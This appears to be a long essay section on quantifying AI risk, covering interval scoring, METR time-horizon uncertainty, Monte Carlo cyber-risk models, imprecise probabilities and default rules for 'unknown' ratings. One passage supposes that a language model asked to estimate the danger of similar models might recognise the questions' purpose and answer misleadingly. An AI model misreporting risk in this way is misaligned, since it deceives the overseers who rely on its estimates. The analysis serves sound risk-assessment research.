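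Such detailed answers take a lot of work. A model with 20 unknown quantities, each estimated for five levels of AI ability, requires 100 questions. Each question asks for four numbers, for a total of 400, and the experts answer everything twice. Murray and colleagues say that a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. In the ransomware study, one expert gave identical estimates for every level of ability. Another gave a figure only a third of the starting value, although the question was how much AI would change it. These answers look more like lapses of attention than considered opinions.

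Adding a second number to each of 30 ratings in an ordinary risk table might take an assessor only an extra hour, mostly spent thinking about what could make the first number wrong. The bigger problem is that a reluctant assessor can use a range to avoid committing to an answer, since "1 to 5" on a five-point scale is never wrong.

### Scoring a range

The interval score penalises ranges that are too wide as well as ranges that miss. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − a, the score is:

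(u − l) + (2/a) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, a is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside the range adds 10 points to the score. If an assessor predicts 2 to 8 incidents and there are 11, the range has a width of 6 and misses by 3, for a score of 6 + 10 × 3 = 36. A colleague who predicted 0 to 12 scores 12, the width of the range.

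| 80% range | Score if there are 5 incidents | Score if there are 9 | Score if there are 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 32 | 52 |
| 2 to 8 | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| 0 to 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An assessor gets the best expected score by giving the range they really believe. Raising the upper end by one incident always adds 1 point but saves 10 points if the outcome is at least that high, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an outcome is above 10%. The assessor should therefore stop where 10% of their belief lies above the range. The same argument puts 10% below it, which leaves the promised 80% inside. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest answers give the best expected score.

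The rule also discourages people from writing 3 when they don't know. Suppose an assessor thinks all five levels are equally likely, and a later investigation will establish the right one. A bare 3 is a range with no width. Scored as an 80% range, it costs nothing if the answer is 3, 10 points if it is 2 or 4, and 20 points if it is 1 or 5, for an average of 12. Writing "1 to 5" always costs 4. Someone with strong evidence for a 3 would still do better by writing 3, because the full range costs 4 points even when the answer is obvious. (Distances between ordinal levels are only a rough guide here, so the score works better on counts or dollars.)

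### Overconfidence and rare catastrophes

People tend to make their ranges too narrow. In many psychological experiments, ranges that people were 90% sure of contained the right answer far less than 90% of the time. Experts do this too, though weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, have done much better. If someone's 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time, and their errors are roughly bell-shaped, the ranges need to be almost twice as wide to contain it 80% of the time.

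Murray and colleagues try to reduce overconfidence by asking experts for both ends of their range as well as a best guess, giving them practice questions, and having superforecasters question their reasoning. These are sensible precautions, but nobody can yet tell how well they work for AI risks, because checking would require outcomes, and the most serious risks have produced none.

Even with years of data, the interval score would be of little use for a catastrophe's probability. Suppose an assessor puts the yearly chance that the runaway agent does lasting damage at 0.1% to 10%, and a year passes without any. The assessor then knows that the damage didn't happen but not how probable it was, so there is no number to compare with the range.

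A range can be checked against the size of the actual loss, but an 80% range may leave out the catastrophe. For the runaway agent, with its 1% chance of a billion-dollar loss, an honest 80% range is $0 to $1 million. An assessor who had never thought of the billion-dollar loss could give the same range, and the two would get the same score whatever happened. A 99.9% range would have to include that loss, but a correct 99.9% range misses only once in a thousand cases, so testing it would take thousands of comparable agents, which nobody has.

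### A time horizon of 12 hours

METR's time horizons show how much a single number can leave out. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

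Quoting only "12 hours" omits a range whose top is 12 times its bottom. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the range covers about two years of progress. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about five hours. If that estimate was right, the new model's horizon might have been anywhere from barely longer to 13 times as long. The midpoint of the range is about 36 hours, three times the headline figure, so a reader given only one of these two numbers could not work out the other.

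The range is so wide because the test contains few long tasks. According to a note from METR (2026), its roughly 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon far beyond the longest task. Newer models have made this problem worse. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

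A lower confidence level would make the same evidence look firmer. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* pointed out that METR could have published ranges at about 70% confidence. If the uncertainty on each side of 12 hours is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, that range would be about 8 to 29 hours, a third of the published width.

Even the 95% range covers only some of the possible errors. METR says the range reflects which tasks happened to be in the test, and lists the choice of statistical model as a separate source of uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong user called ErnestScribbler added uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, which widened the ranges by 14%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which could turn 12 hours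 into 5 or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any one AI model's horizon.

The distance between two horizons is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder as the logarithm of human time rises. He found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also did better on a set of proper scoring rules, which can be applied here because the systems either complete a task or fail it.

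Cotra's own forecast shows that an interval is hard to score when the outcome is uncertain too. In January 2026 she put the longest horizon at the end of the year at 24 hours, with a 60% range of about 15 to 40. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The score for a 60% range is its width plus 5 points for each hour the true value falls outside it, so she would score 40 if the true horizon were 12 hours, 25 if it were 30, and 155 if it were 66. A measurement as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would be compatible with all three horizons.

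### Carrying distributions through a chain of events

Experts find it hard to give a sensible range for a whole catastrophe, so risk modellers often split it into steps. SaferAI's method starts with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a small company with ransomware. The modellers first consider attackers who make almost no use of AI, and estimate the number of groups, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain test problems. When a developer tests a new model, the results determine which of these estimates apply.

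A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each quantity from the experts' distributions, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of the expected yearly loss.

For example, suppose the best guesses are 100 groups, each making 10 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success per attempt and $200,000 of damage per success. These multiply to $10 million of damage a year. Now suppose each of the four figures has an 80% chance of lying between a third of its best guess and three times it, with a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

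| Relation between the four figures | 80% range for the yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | $1.1 million to $90 million |
| All too high or too low together | $0.12 million to $810 million |

The top of the range is nine times as high in the second row, although both rows use the same four ranges from the experts. Even if the figures are unrelated, the mean loss is about $43 million, four times the result of multiplying the best guesses.

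Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such relations. Murray and colleagues account for some of them. Their experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and each simulated draw takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's figures stay together. But the method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, though easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

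SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts provided the AI estimates for only one, and language models playing experts provided them for the other eight. The AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine. They reduced it in the other two, espionage by the most capable hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies.

Part of that fall came from narrow ranges. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder the attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones for attacks without AI. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates a mean by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, and dividing by six. An overconfident range can therefore hide tail risk, much as a middle rating does. If the three values are 1, 10 and 200, the mean is about 40. If an overconfident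 expert changes the ends to 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10, although the most likely value is still 10.

On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty. These differences are a reason to expect the other eight models to understate the risk, unless the human experts were too pessimistic. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They also recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because they asked experts how uncertain they were about the average loss, not how much worse than average a single attack could be.

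### Bands and written scenarios

In a less demanding approach, assessors estimate only the order of magnitude. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They start from a method used for nuclear plants and spacecraft, in which engineers trace how a failure could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. Engineers can often take those probabilities from records of component failures, but AI has few such records. Assessors using the adapted method therefore choose broad bands of likelihood and severity, and they must write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook collects the results in a report card.

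Broad bands avoid false precision, but uncertainty still grows when an assessor multiplies several of them together. Suppose the chance that a model has a dangerous ability is 10% to 100%, the chance that someone then misuses it is 1% to 10%, and the chance that the misuse causes a disaster is 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying the low ends gives one in a million, and multiplying the high ends gives one in a thousand. If the assessor then has to choose one tenfold band for the whole risk, that band leaves out two thirds of the range (on a logarithmic scale). The assessor's written assumptions may be more useful than the band, because another assessor can check them.

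Both methods work only for scenarios that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate their probabilities and losses. The two groups would work independently and repeat the exercise, adding events to the list each round. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to temper both exaggerated fears and complacency, since underwriters would give little weight to implausible scenarios.

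The American terrorism insurance programme shows that the loss half of this is practical. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe its 2026 exercise, in which terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

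Applying this to AI would be harder. The essay acknowledges that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, whereas the Virginia scenario is narrowly limited. Underwriters would also have to estimate a probability, which the terrorism exercise doesn't require, and they usually have more data than anyone has on AI. A detailed scenario could therefore give a fairly narrow range for the loss but leave the probability uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

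### Disputes among risk modellers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a 22-person workshop disagreed about how detailed a model should be. Adding steps can make a scenario more realistic, but it also adds relations to estimate. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that can be related from 10 to 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, which the paper calls "rarely justified", since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating all 45 relations from sparse data might add more error than it removes, so several participants doubted that complex models were worth the effort. A modeller could instead ask experts for the total loss directly, but it would then be harder to see why they disagree.

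The experts also disagreed about who should supply the numbers. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some participants wanted to try superforecasters or language models, and others doubted that either could judge such technical questions. Language models are cheap and fast, but using them to estimate the danger of similar models is circular. A model that recognised the purpose of the questions might also have a reason to give misleading answers.

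Even with more detail and better experts, an estimate would leave out any scenario that nobody modelled. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound may be enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe needs an upper bound. The top of a simulated 95% range can be mistaken for an upper bound on total risk, but it covers only the scenarios in the model.

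Nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. Modellers can test parts of them, for example by measuring in a trial how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' estimate. They can also change each assumption in turn to see which ones matter. In some cases, plausible changes overturn the conclusions, but this doesn't show which version of the model is right.

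Many participants favoured building several models and comparing them. Similar results would be reassuring if the models used different experts and data, but much less so if they shared a mistaken assumption. Models with different loss estimates may still point to the same decision. Suppose yearly losses from AI-assisted ransomware are $20 million in one model and $2 billion in another, but in both, better backups would prevent more damage than better spam filters. A company can buy the backups without settling which estimate is right, but a regulator who has to act if losses exceed $1 billion does need to settle it. The average of the two estimates is $1.01 billion, just over the regulator's limit, but neither model supports that figure.

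## Imprecise probabilities and the case for a single number

If the regulator has to decide today, the average of her two models of ransomware losses is enough, even though neither model supports it. One model estimates losses of $20 million a year and the other $2 billion. Suppose she thinks each model is equally likely to be right, and that new rules would cost $500 million a year and prevent the losses. Her expected loss without the rules is $1.01 billion a year, more than the rules would cost, so she should introduce them.

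### Folding uncertainty into one probability

The strongest argument for a single number comes from Bayesian decision theory. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief and choose the option with the best expected value. When they are unsure of a probability, they give each possible value a weight and take the weighted average. Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly chance that an AI agent does lasting damage is probably 1%, but might be 10% or 30%, and she gives these values weights of 80%, 15% and 5%. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.8%. If the damage would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $3.8 million, whether she calculates it from the 3.8% or from the three values and their weights.

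The statistician Leonard Savage gave this argument a firmer basis in 1954. He showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if they assigned one exact probability to every event and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome.

None of this supports a middle rating. On the scale where level 3 means 5% to 20%, the assessor's 3.8% is a 2, and someone with different weights might get a 1 or a 4. An assessor who writes 3 because she has no idea has skipped the averaging that the Bayesian argument depends on.

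Bayesians can also tell a well-supported 50% from one that reflects ignorance, because new evidence moves the second further. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses will go from 50% to about 50.5% after one more head, while someone who has never seen it tossed, and who thinks every degree of bias equally likely, will go from 50% to 67% after seeing one head.

The weak point is where the weights come from when there is little evidence. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga then asks how probable it is that the next object is toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags, and no symmetry that would let us apply the principle of indifference. Anyone can name a number, such as 54%, but it is hard to justify choosing it over 18%.

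### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making* sets out his example of two urns, each with 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Ellsberg thought people would tend to bet on the first urn. If they do so both when red is the winning color and when black is, they seem to think that the second urn gives each color a chance below 50%, even though the two chances must add up to 100%.

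Another version uses one urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II, which implies they think red is more probable than blue. Many of them also prefer IV to III. Both of those bets win on yellow, so this preference implies they think blue is more probable than red.

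In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) regarded this behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and thought many reasonable people did not want to follow Savage's conditions in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions two doubts. Some experiments suggest the pattern is rarer than researchers had assumed. People may also avoid the unknown colours because they suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage, which is compatible with exact probabilities.

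A gambler can also make the unknown proportion irrelevant by tossing a fair coin to choose between betting on blue and betting on yellow. That gives a one-third chance of winning whatever the mix, so the gambler has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red. This helps less with an AI risk, because the people exposed to it can't choose which outcome to bet on.

### Lower and upper probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley argued that when there is little evidence about a claim, beliefs about it should be indeterminate. An imprecise probability represents such a belief as a set of probability distributions, which may include every distribution the evidence doesn't rule out. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee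 whose members each hold an exact opinion.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens. Someone who gives the event a single probability of 20% will buy the ticket for anything below $20 and sell it for anything above. Someone with a range of 1% to 30% will buy below $1 and sell above $30, and may refuse to trade at any price in between.

Every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5 if the coin is known to be fair, but the set can include every probability from 0 to 1 if nobody has tested the coin. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases, which hides the difference between knowing the chances are even and not knowing the chances. One measure of how much the evidence leaves undetermined subtracts the lower probabilities of an event and of its opposite from 1. The result is 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0 for the fair coin, 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 for the untested one, and 1 − (0.01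 + 0.70) = 0.29 for a harm with a probability of 0.01 to 0.30. It is always 0 when single probabilities are used.

A wide range can reflect conflicting evidence rather than a lack of evidence. For example, the range may be wide if two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased.

Exact probabilities can also produce a range when nobody knows how the events are related. Suppose a filter misses 30% of attacks on an AI system and a monitor misses 20%. If the misses are unrelated, 6% of attacks get past both. If every attack that fools the monitor also fools the filter, the figure is 20%, and if each always catches what the other misses, it is zero. The evidence supports a range of 0 to 20%, and an assessor who writes 6% has assumed without evidence that the misses are unrelated.

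Averaging experts' probabilities can distort such relations, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose one expert gives each of two safeguards a 1/3 chance of failing, another gives each 2/3, and both think the failures are unrelated. The experts then put the chance of both safeguards failing at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to about 28%. But averaging their figures for each safeguard gives 1/2, and if the failures were unrelated, both would happen only 25% of the time. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that the failures are linked, which both experts reject.

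### One safeguard under six rules

Someone who uses a set of probabilities still has to make a decision. Suppose the probability of a harm lies between 0.01 and 0.30, the harm would cost 100, and a safeguard that prevents it costs 20. Without the safeguard, the expected cost of the harm is between 1 and 30. Buying the safeguard is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.20, but the range includes values above and below that figure.

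Someone might use the midpoint of the range, 0.155, which gives an expected harm of 15.5. That is less than the loss of 20 with the safeguard, so they would not buy it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare three other rules. The first judges each option by its worst expected value, which is a loss of 30 without the safeguard and 20 with it, so it favours buying. E-admissibility allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Here it allows both, because doing nothing is best at 0.01 and buying is best at 0.30. Maximality rules out an option only if some other single option is better under every probability in the set, so it also allows both. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, also discusses judging each option by its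 best expected value, which favours doing nothing.

| Rule | Safeguard costs 20 | Safeguard costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One probability of 3.8%, from the weights above | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| Midpoint of the range | Don't buy | Buy |
| Worst expected value | Buy | Buy |
| Best expected value | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either |
| Maximality | Either | Either |

If the safeguard costs 5, the midpoint rule gives a different answer, but E-admissibility and maximality still allow either choice, because the safeguard isn't worth 5 at probabilities below 0.05. The six rules all agree only if the safeguard costs less than 1 or more than 30. An organisation that adopts a permissive rule therefore needs to settle in advance who will decide when the rule allows either choice.

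The midpoint also differs from the Bayesian answer, because it adds a belief that the assessor may not hold. The assessor with the three weighted possibilities has the same range, 1% to 30%, but most of her belief is at the bottom, so she wouldn't pay 5 for the safeguard. Judging by the worst expected value gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the top of the range. If one pessimistic engineer persuades the others to raise it from 30% to 60%, then under this rule the company should pay up to 60 for the safeguard, even if nobody has learned anything.

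E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, but can differ when there are three. Suppose the company could also spend 11 on a measure that halves the probability of harm. Doing nothing has a lower expected cost than this half measure at probabilities below 0.22, and the full safeguard has a lower expected cost above 0.18. The half measure is therefore not the best choice at any probability, so E-admissibility rules it out. But neither alternative beats it across the whole range, so maximality allows it, much as committees often settle on a compromise that no member would choose alone.

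An example from Schervish and colleagues shows that decision rules for imprecise probabilities can conflict. The probability of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and someone can bet on heads for a prize of 1, bet on tails for the same prize, or take a certain 0.4. Choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value means taking the 0.4, since each bet might be worth only 0.25. E-admissibility rules out the 0.4 because, whatever the probability in that range, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5.

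### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person must have exact probabilities, because there is no good rule for making decisions with imprecise ones. He imagines someone who knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The first bet loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

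If her probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%, the first bet is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. A permissive rule applied to each bet separately lets her refuse both and end up with nothing, which Elga considers irrational. Someone with an exact probability would never refuse both, because she would refuse the first only if she thought rain more than 60% likely, and the second only if she thought it less than 40% likely.

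Elga rejects several ways to keep a bettor from refusing both bets. The midpoint rule would work, but it would also require her to place a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and that value is as arbitrary as an exact probability. Her range might instead narrow to 60% to 80% when she refuses the first bet. But if an action could change her probabilities in this way, merely putting on a rain poncho could make someone confident of rain. She might also commit herself to taking the second bet if she refuses the first. Elga objects that once the first bet is gone, the second has the same consequences as if it were the only bet she had been offered, so her earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

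Chandler replied in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him and others with pointing out that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Judging options by their worst expected value forbids refusing both if the person looks ahead. She can see that if she takes the first bet she will also take the second, to secure the $5, and that if she refuses the first she will refuse the second. A certain $5 is better than nothing, so she takes the first. Other philosophers defend rules that permit refusing both bets and deny that doing so is always irrational.

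The practical lesson for an organisation is to consider related decisions together, even when it uses exact probabilities. If one department thinks rain is 70% likely and refuses the first bet, and another thinks it is 30% likely and refuses the second, the organisation loses the $5.

### When learning widens the range

New evidence can make an imprecise probability less precise, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrated it with a coin puzzle. Suppose an observer has no idea whether some claim is true. Someone who knows paints over the markings on a fair coin, writes the right answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the wrong answer on the tails side, and tosses it. Before looking, the observer gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. The coin lands with "true" facing up, so it landed heads only if the claim is true. The observer's probability for heads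 is now the same as for the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be just as wide if the coin had landed with "false" facing up.

As a result, free information can make a decision worse on average, which a standard result rules out for exact probabilities. Suppose the observer can win $12 on heads or lose $10 on tails. Before looking, the bet has an expected value of $1. After looking, its worst expected value is −$10 whichever word is showing, so someone who judges bets by their worst expected value would turn it down and would have done better not to look.

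Defenders reply that the range should widen. In a group whose members hold different exact opinions about the claim, everyone can agree on 0.5 for heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, although nobody has reasoned badly. Similarly, when the model passed a safety test, an exact 10% chance of danger became a range of 1.1% to 10%. The assessor now has one more test result, so the wider range does not mean that the evidence is weaker.

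### Starting from no idea at all

Someone whose starting probability is the whole range from 0 to 1 cannot learn from ordinary evidence. Suppose a model is either safe or dangerous, and three independent tests each give a result that is ten times as likely if it is dangerous. Together the results multiply the odds of danger by 1,000, but the range still runs from 0 to 1.

| Chance of danger before the tests | Chance of danger after the tests |
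|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 0.01% to 99.99% | 9% to almost 100% |
| 1% to 99% | 91% to almost 100% |

The full range from 0 to 1 doesn't change because it includes certainty at both ends, and evidence like this can't change a certainty. Excluding 0 and 1 doesn't help if the set still contains probabilities arbitrarily close to them.

Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, which he thought a trivial state of belief, and pointed out that a range slightly narrower than the full one can lead to reasonable conclusions. But those conclusions then depend heavily on the exact starting range. In the table, lowering the bottom of the range from 1% to 0.01% reduces its value after the tests from 91% to 9%, and an assessor with almost no evidence has little basis for choosing between 1% and 0.01%.

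Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, suggests that the problem is quite general, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise probabilities avoids it. It is safest for a risk assessor to give the full range only when the evidence excludes nothing, and to replace it as soon as there is some reason to exclude an extreme.

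### Scoring imprecise forecasts

The interval score rewards honest ranges for quantities such as the number of incidents. For exact probabilities of events, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Like the interval score, the Brier score is lowest on average for forecasters who state what they believe.

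In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane tried to extend scoring rules that reward honest forecasts to forecasts given as ranges. If the score uses whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome, a forecast of 0 to 1 is always perfect. Adding the width of the range as a penalty can make an exact forecast score better than an honest range. A forecast of 0.25 to 0.75 then receives a total penalty of 9/16 whatever happens, while an exact 0.5 receives only 1/4. They proved that no continuous, single-number scoring rule can make the honest range the uniquely best forecast in every case.

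In one of their examples, they combined two versions of the Brier score, one that encourages honest reporting of the lower end of a range and one that does the same for the upper end. Under the combined score, a forecaster who has no idea and honestly reports 0 to 1 gets a penalty of 2, whether or not the event happens. If she reports 0.5 instead, her penalty is 1.5 either way. An organisation that used this score would reward people who know nothing for reporting the middle value.

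Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the two scores separate and using the second only to break ties in the first. To encourage honest reporting of the lower end, they add 1 to the first score's penalty whenever the event doesn't happen. For a forecaster who judges by the worst expected score, the worst case is then the lowest probability in her set, so she does best by reporting it. The second score does the reverse for the upper end. This method works only for forecasters who follow certain decision rules, and it doesn't produce the single figure an organisation would want for ranking its assessors.

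Later work has only partly solved the problem. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalise the impossibility result and propose a weaker requirement that a score for ranges can meet. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) was still motivated by the lack of suitable scores, and tries to design new ones. Until such methods are well tested, an organisation would do better to judge ranges of probability by the reasons behind them than by a score.

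### Cluelessness

Whether probabilities should be exact matters a great deal to people who try to do good over the very long run. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two situations. In the simpler one, an act such as helping someone across a road might, through a long chain of accidents, cause a disaster or prevent one, but we have no reason to expect either, so the two possibilities seem to cancel out. In the harder one, there are real arguments on both sides that nobody knows how to weigh. Saving children's lives, for example, may affect the size of future populations, for better or worse.

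Suppose a donation does 10 units of visible good and has a long-run effect of 1,000 units, which may be good or bad. If p is the probability that the long-run effect is good, the expected total is 10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p), or 2,000p − 990. Lowering p from 0.50 to 0.49 changes the expected total from 10 to −10. If p can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected total ranges from −190 to 210, and maximality permits both giving and not giving. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen used this kind of reasoning to argue that many popular rankings of good causes are hard to justify.

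One reply is to insist on exact probabilities. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, relies on Elga to dismiss the related argument that people have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. But Elga argues only that a rational person has some exact probability, and he explicitly allows that the same evidence may permit several. Two donors with the same evidence could therefore settle on 0.50 and 0.49, and only the first should give. An exact probability gives each donor an answer but no reason to think it is the right one.

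Cluelessness arises when even the best estimate of the range of probabilities rules out none of the options. For most AI safeguards, though, the range rules out at least one. In the example with a harm of 100, nobody should pay 40 for the safeguard, whichever probability in the range is right.

### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle developed potential surprise theory for situations where nobody can list every outcome. Derbyshire (2026) argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* that risk analysts should revive it. For each outcome, an assessor rates how surprised she would be if it happened, given how the world looks today. The scale might run from 0, for something perfectly possible, to 10, for something she thinks impossible.

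Scores on the surprise scale do not have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose an assessor gives one kind of AI accident a probability of 60%, another 30%, and "anything else" 10%. She then discovers a third kind, gives it 25%, and keeps 5% for anything else. The first two must now share 70% instead of 90%. With surprise scores, she could give the new accident a 1 and leave the other scores alone. Derbyshire worries that such revisions to probabilities can lower the probability of a very harmful scenario until policymakers ignore it. He also cites evidence that people give a catch-all category too little probability. For example, they may rate the chance of being late tomorrow for any reason lower than the sum of the chances they would give separately to oversleeping, traffic and other causes.

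Bayesians have a good answer to the first worry. If only one of the accidents can happen and the new one has a 25% chance, the others are less likely than the assessor thought, so she should lower her estimates for them. If several can happen together, their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. Derbyshire largely concedes this for a single event considered alone, but argues that probabilities still direct people's attention to what they already know, while asking about surprise encourages them to imagine more.

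To make a decision, the assessor picks the most striking gain and the most striking loss for each option, based on their size and how surprising they would be. In Derbyshire's example, a business investment's most striking loss is $10,000, with a surprise score of about 3, and its most striking gain is $25,000, with a score of about 4. The investor compares this pair with the pairs for other investments. The theory has no rule for how much surprise should offset how much money, so two people with the same scores could reasonably choose differently.

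Derbyshire suggests that attention to extremes might have led Britain to impose a strict quarantine at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. That is plausible, but an economic collapse caused by quarantine would also have been a striking loss, and he accepts that Shackle never directly addressed how to compare losses measured in different units. The evidence for asking about surprise is more useful. In a randomised trial that Derbyshire describes, people asked for surprising values gave more extreme ones than people asked for "extreme, yet still probable" values. This suggests that asking "what would surprise you?" on an AI risk form could draw out more of the extreme possibilities, although the trial did not directly test Shackle's theory. The 0 to 10 scale may be less of an improvement, because an assessor who has no idea how surprised to be can still write 5.

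## "Unknown" as a category of its own

A separate "unknown" box means that an assessor who has no idea does not have to enter the middle value. But someone still has to set a budget, rank the risks or approve a launch, and "unknown" is not a number they can use. The organisation therefore needs a default rule for handling unknowns, as a scorecard needs one for missing evidence.

### Four default rules

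Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of 40 AI agents is unsafe. Her testers find six unsafe agents among the 30 they can examine, and they can't get access to the other ten. If she counts the untested agents as safe, the share is 6/40, or 15%. If she leaves them out or assumes they are like the rest, it is 6/30, or 20%. If she counts them all as unsafe, it is 16/40, or 40%. She can also make no assumption about them and report a range of 15% to 40%.

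The range is enough when both ends lead to the same decision. If the regulator's policy is to inspect the whole industry when more than 10% of agents are unsafe, she can start now. If her limit is 30%, she needs more tests, though not necessarily all ten. If the testers clear four of the missing agents, the number of unsafe ones can't exceed 12, which is exactly 30%, so she can stop testing.

| Default rule | Where it works | Where it goes wrong |
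|---|---|---|
| Count as harmless | The possible harm is small, as with the memo tool | People can hide a serious risk by not looking for it |
| Count as average | A budget covers many similar risks, and chance decided which ones went unrated | The unrated risks are newer or stranger than the rest |
| Count as the worst case | The harm to prevent is severe, and the safeguards are cheap or temporary | Staff have to rank a long list with many unknowns |
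| Report bounds | The figure describes a whole group, or both ends point to the same choice | Someone has to act today and the two ends disagree |

### The Red List's "Data Deficient" species

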